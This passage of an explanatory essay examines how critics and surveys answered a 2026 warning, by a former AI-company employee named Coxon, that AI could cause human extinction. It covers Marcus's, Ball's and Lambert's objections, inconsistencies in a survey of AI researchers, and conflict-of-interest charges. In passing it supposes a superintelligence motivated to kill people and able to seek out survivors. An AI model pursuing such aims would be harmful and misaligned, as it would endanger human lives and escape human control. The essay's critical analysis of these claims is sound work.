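Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, defended Coxon against smears but disputed the alarm Anderson Cooper voiced on television. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that three years inside the two companies qualified Coxon to describe how people there think, but did not make him or his colleagues experts on war or on how human societies survive. Marcus has never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligence with a motive to kill everyone would do it.

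Brian Martin raised the same objection to the biologists of 1983 when he asked how nuclear winter would kill the sheep farmers of Tasmania. The objection is weaker against an AI that is trying to kill people because, unlike smoke, it could seek out survivors. But it does show that knowing how to build a model covers only the first part of the argument. Marcus's title rejects a stronger claim than the one in Coxon's post, which contained the word "could".

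In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that journalists asked too little about where the claims came from and assumed that the people making the technology must know best. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball believes the industry has imposed the story of a machine that could destroy humanity, and that this story flatters the men who build the technology.

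Ball's complaint about the interviews seems fair, since a presenter's astonishment doesn't help viewers judge an estimate. His claim about the story's origin is weaker, because he himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the warnings of Stephen Hawking, and neither man was selling a chatbot. The industry's interest in the story also doesn't settle whether it is true.

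Nathan Lambert believes that Coxon was sincere and that his message spread through fear, because fear is the simplest story. He puts the chance of complete extinction "so low it isn't worth discussing", but takes seriously the risk that AI could help people attack infrastructure or use biological weapons. He doubts the usual account of how superintelligence would arise, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. He thinks AI is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and that human and organisational bottlenecks would slow the process.

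Lambert also notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before posting, and that Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic media coordination rather than a political conspiracy. Planning publicity is no more dishonest here than it was in 1983. But Lambert worries about the effect on everyone else, because he expects people who want faster development to dismiss all safety work as mass delusion. That would leave little room for someone who fears AI disasters but not extinction.

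Forlini made the practical criticism that Coxon offered no documents or examples of negligence and left the public with nothing to do. The experiments on fear appeals suggest that frightened people may turn away if they see no useful action. Coxon's warning did contain requests. NDTV quotes a call for "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and his post urged researchers at the companies to demand different conditions. But most of the 150 million views came from people who could not carry out these requests.

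### What AI researchers report when someone asks

An anonymous survey inside the leading AI companies could test Coxon's claim about what AI builders believe. Lambert thinks a substantial group at these companies, though perhaps not a majority, holds views like his. Marks wrote that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones. The same survey could test both statements.

The best-known survey covers a wider population. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked some how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely it was that humans' *inability to control* future AI systems would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%.

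Those two answers are inconsistent, because a catastrophe from losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe from AI and so cannot be more likely than all kinds together. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. An editor could therefore write "AI researchers see a 5% risk" or "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk" from the same survey without saying anything false.

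Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers as a group gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be much less than 69 years apart.

Critics have other reasons for caution. Only about 15% of those invited took part, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to respond. The question combined extinction with permanent loss of power, which some respondents may consider far more likely. Grace and her colleagues also acknowledged that expertise in building AI is not expertise in forecasting. A survey that asked researchers to name their greatest worry might find few who chose extinction, even if most would give it a 5% chance when asked directly. Some might choose misinformation, for example, because it is happening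 now.

The survey is still a better guide to the field than a list of famous people's guesses. Estimates on Axios' list range from 99.99%, given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Dario Amodei's January essay offered only "good" odds, but he has elsewhere put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%. Some of these people are estimating the chance of extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Hinton, who says 10 to 20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

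Hubinger's estimate is also a personal probability. It is higher than the survey's 5%, even though it covers only ten years and the survey question behind that figure had no deadline. It is the considered opinion of one well-informed person who is more worried than most of his field was in 2023. The survey predates the incidents of 2026, so the field may have moved closer to his view.

### Is extinction talk a sales pitch?

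Fortune (2026) reports that sceptics see the companies' warnings as a way of making their products seem all-powerful. VandeHei and Allen describe another charge, that the companies want regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Marcus argues that investors put in billions more each time somebody predicts the end of the world, and he thinks the people giving the warnings have enriched the companies without meaning to.

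The first two versions accuse the speakers of bad faith, which fits Coxon's case poorly. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested. Forlini slightly overstates this by writing that he "gave up his shares", because he did not yet own them. He still holds equity in OpenAI, so he could profit if frightening the public raised the value of AI companies, though he accused OpenAI, too, of gambling with people's lives.

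Suppose a sincerely worried employee is ten times as likely as a promoter to quit so soon before a payday. A listener who at first thought Coxon equally likely to be either should then be about 91% confident that he is sincere. But his resignation is almost no evidence about whether he is right. People have given up careers for mistaken beliefs, and those who quit over a danger are likely to be among the most worried employees. Colleagues who think the risk is negligible have no reason to resign, and nobody reports their decision to stay.

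Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs, so they gave up less. Hubinger's admission about the missing plan still embarrassed their employer, though an investor might read it as a sign of how powerful the product could become. None of this refutes Marcus's version of the charge, which does not require anyone to be insincere. However, he offers no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, and investors had many other reasons to invest in fast-growing companies.

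The charge does identify a conflict of interest, which reporters should mention, as they would if a drug company described the dangers of its own drug. But a conflict of interest doesn't show whether the danger is real. To judge that, reporters would need evidence from people the AI company does not pay, and the public would need to hear which parts of the warning are based on tests, a scenario or somebody's opinion.
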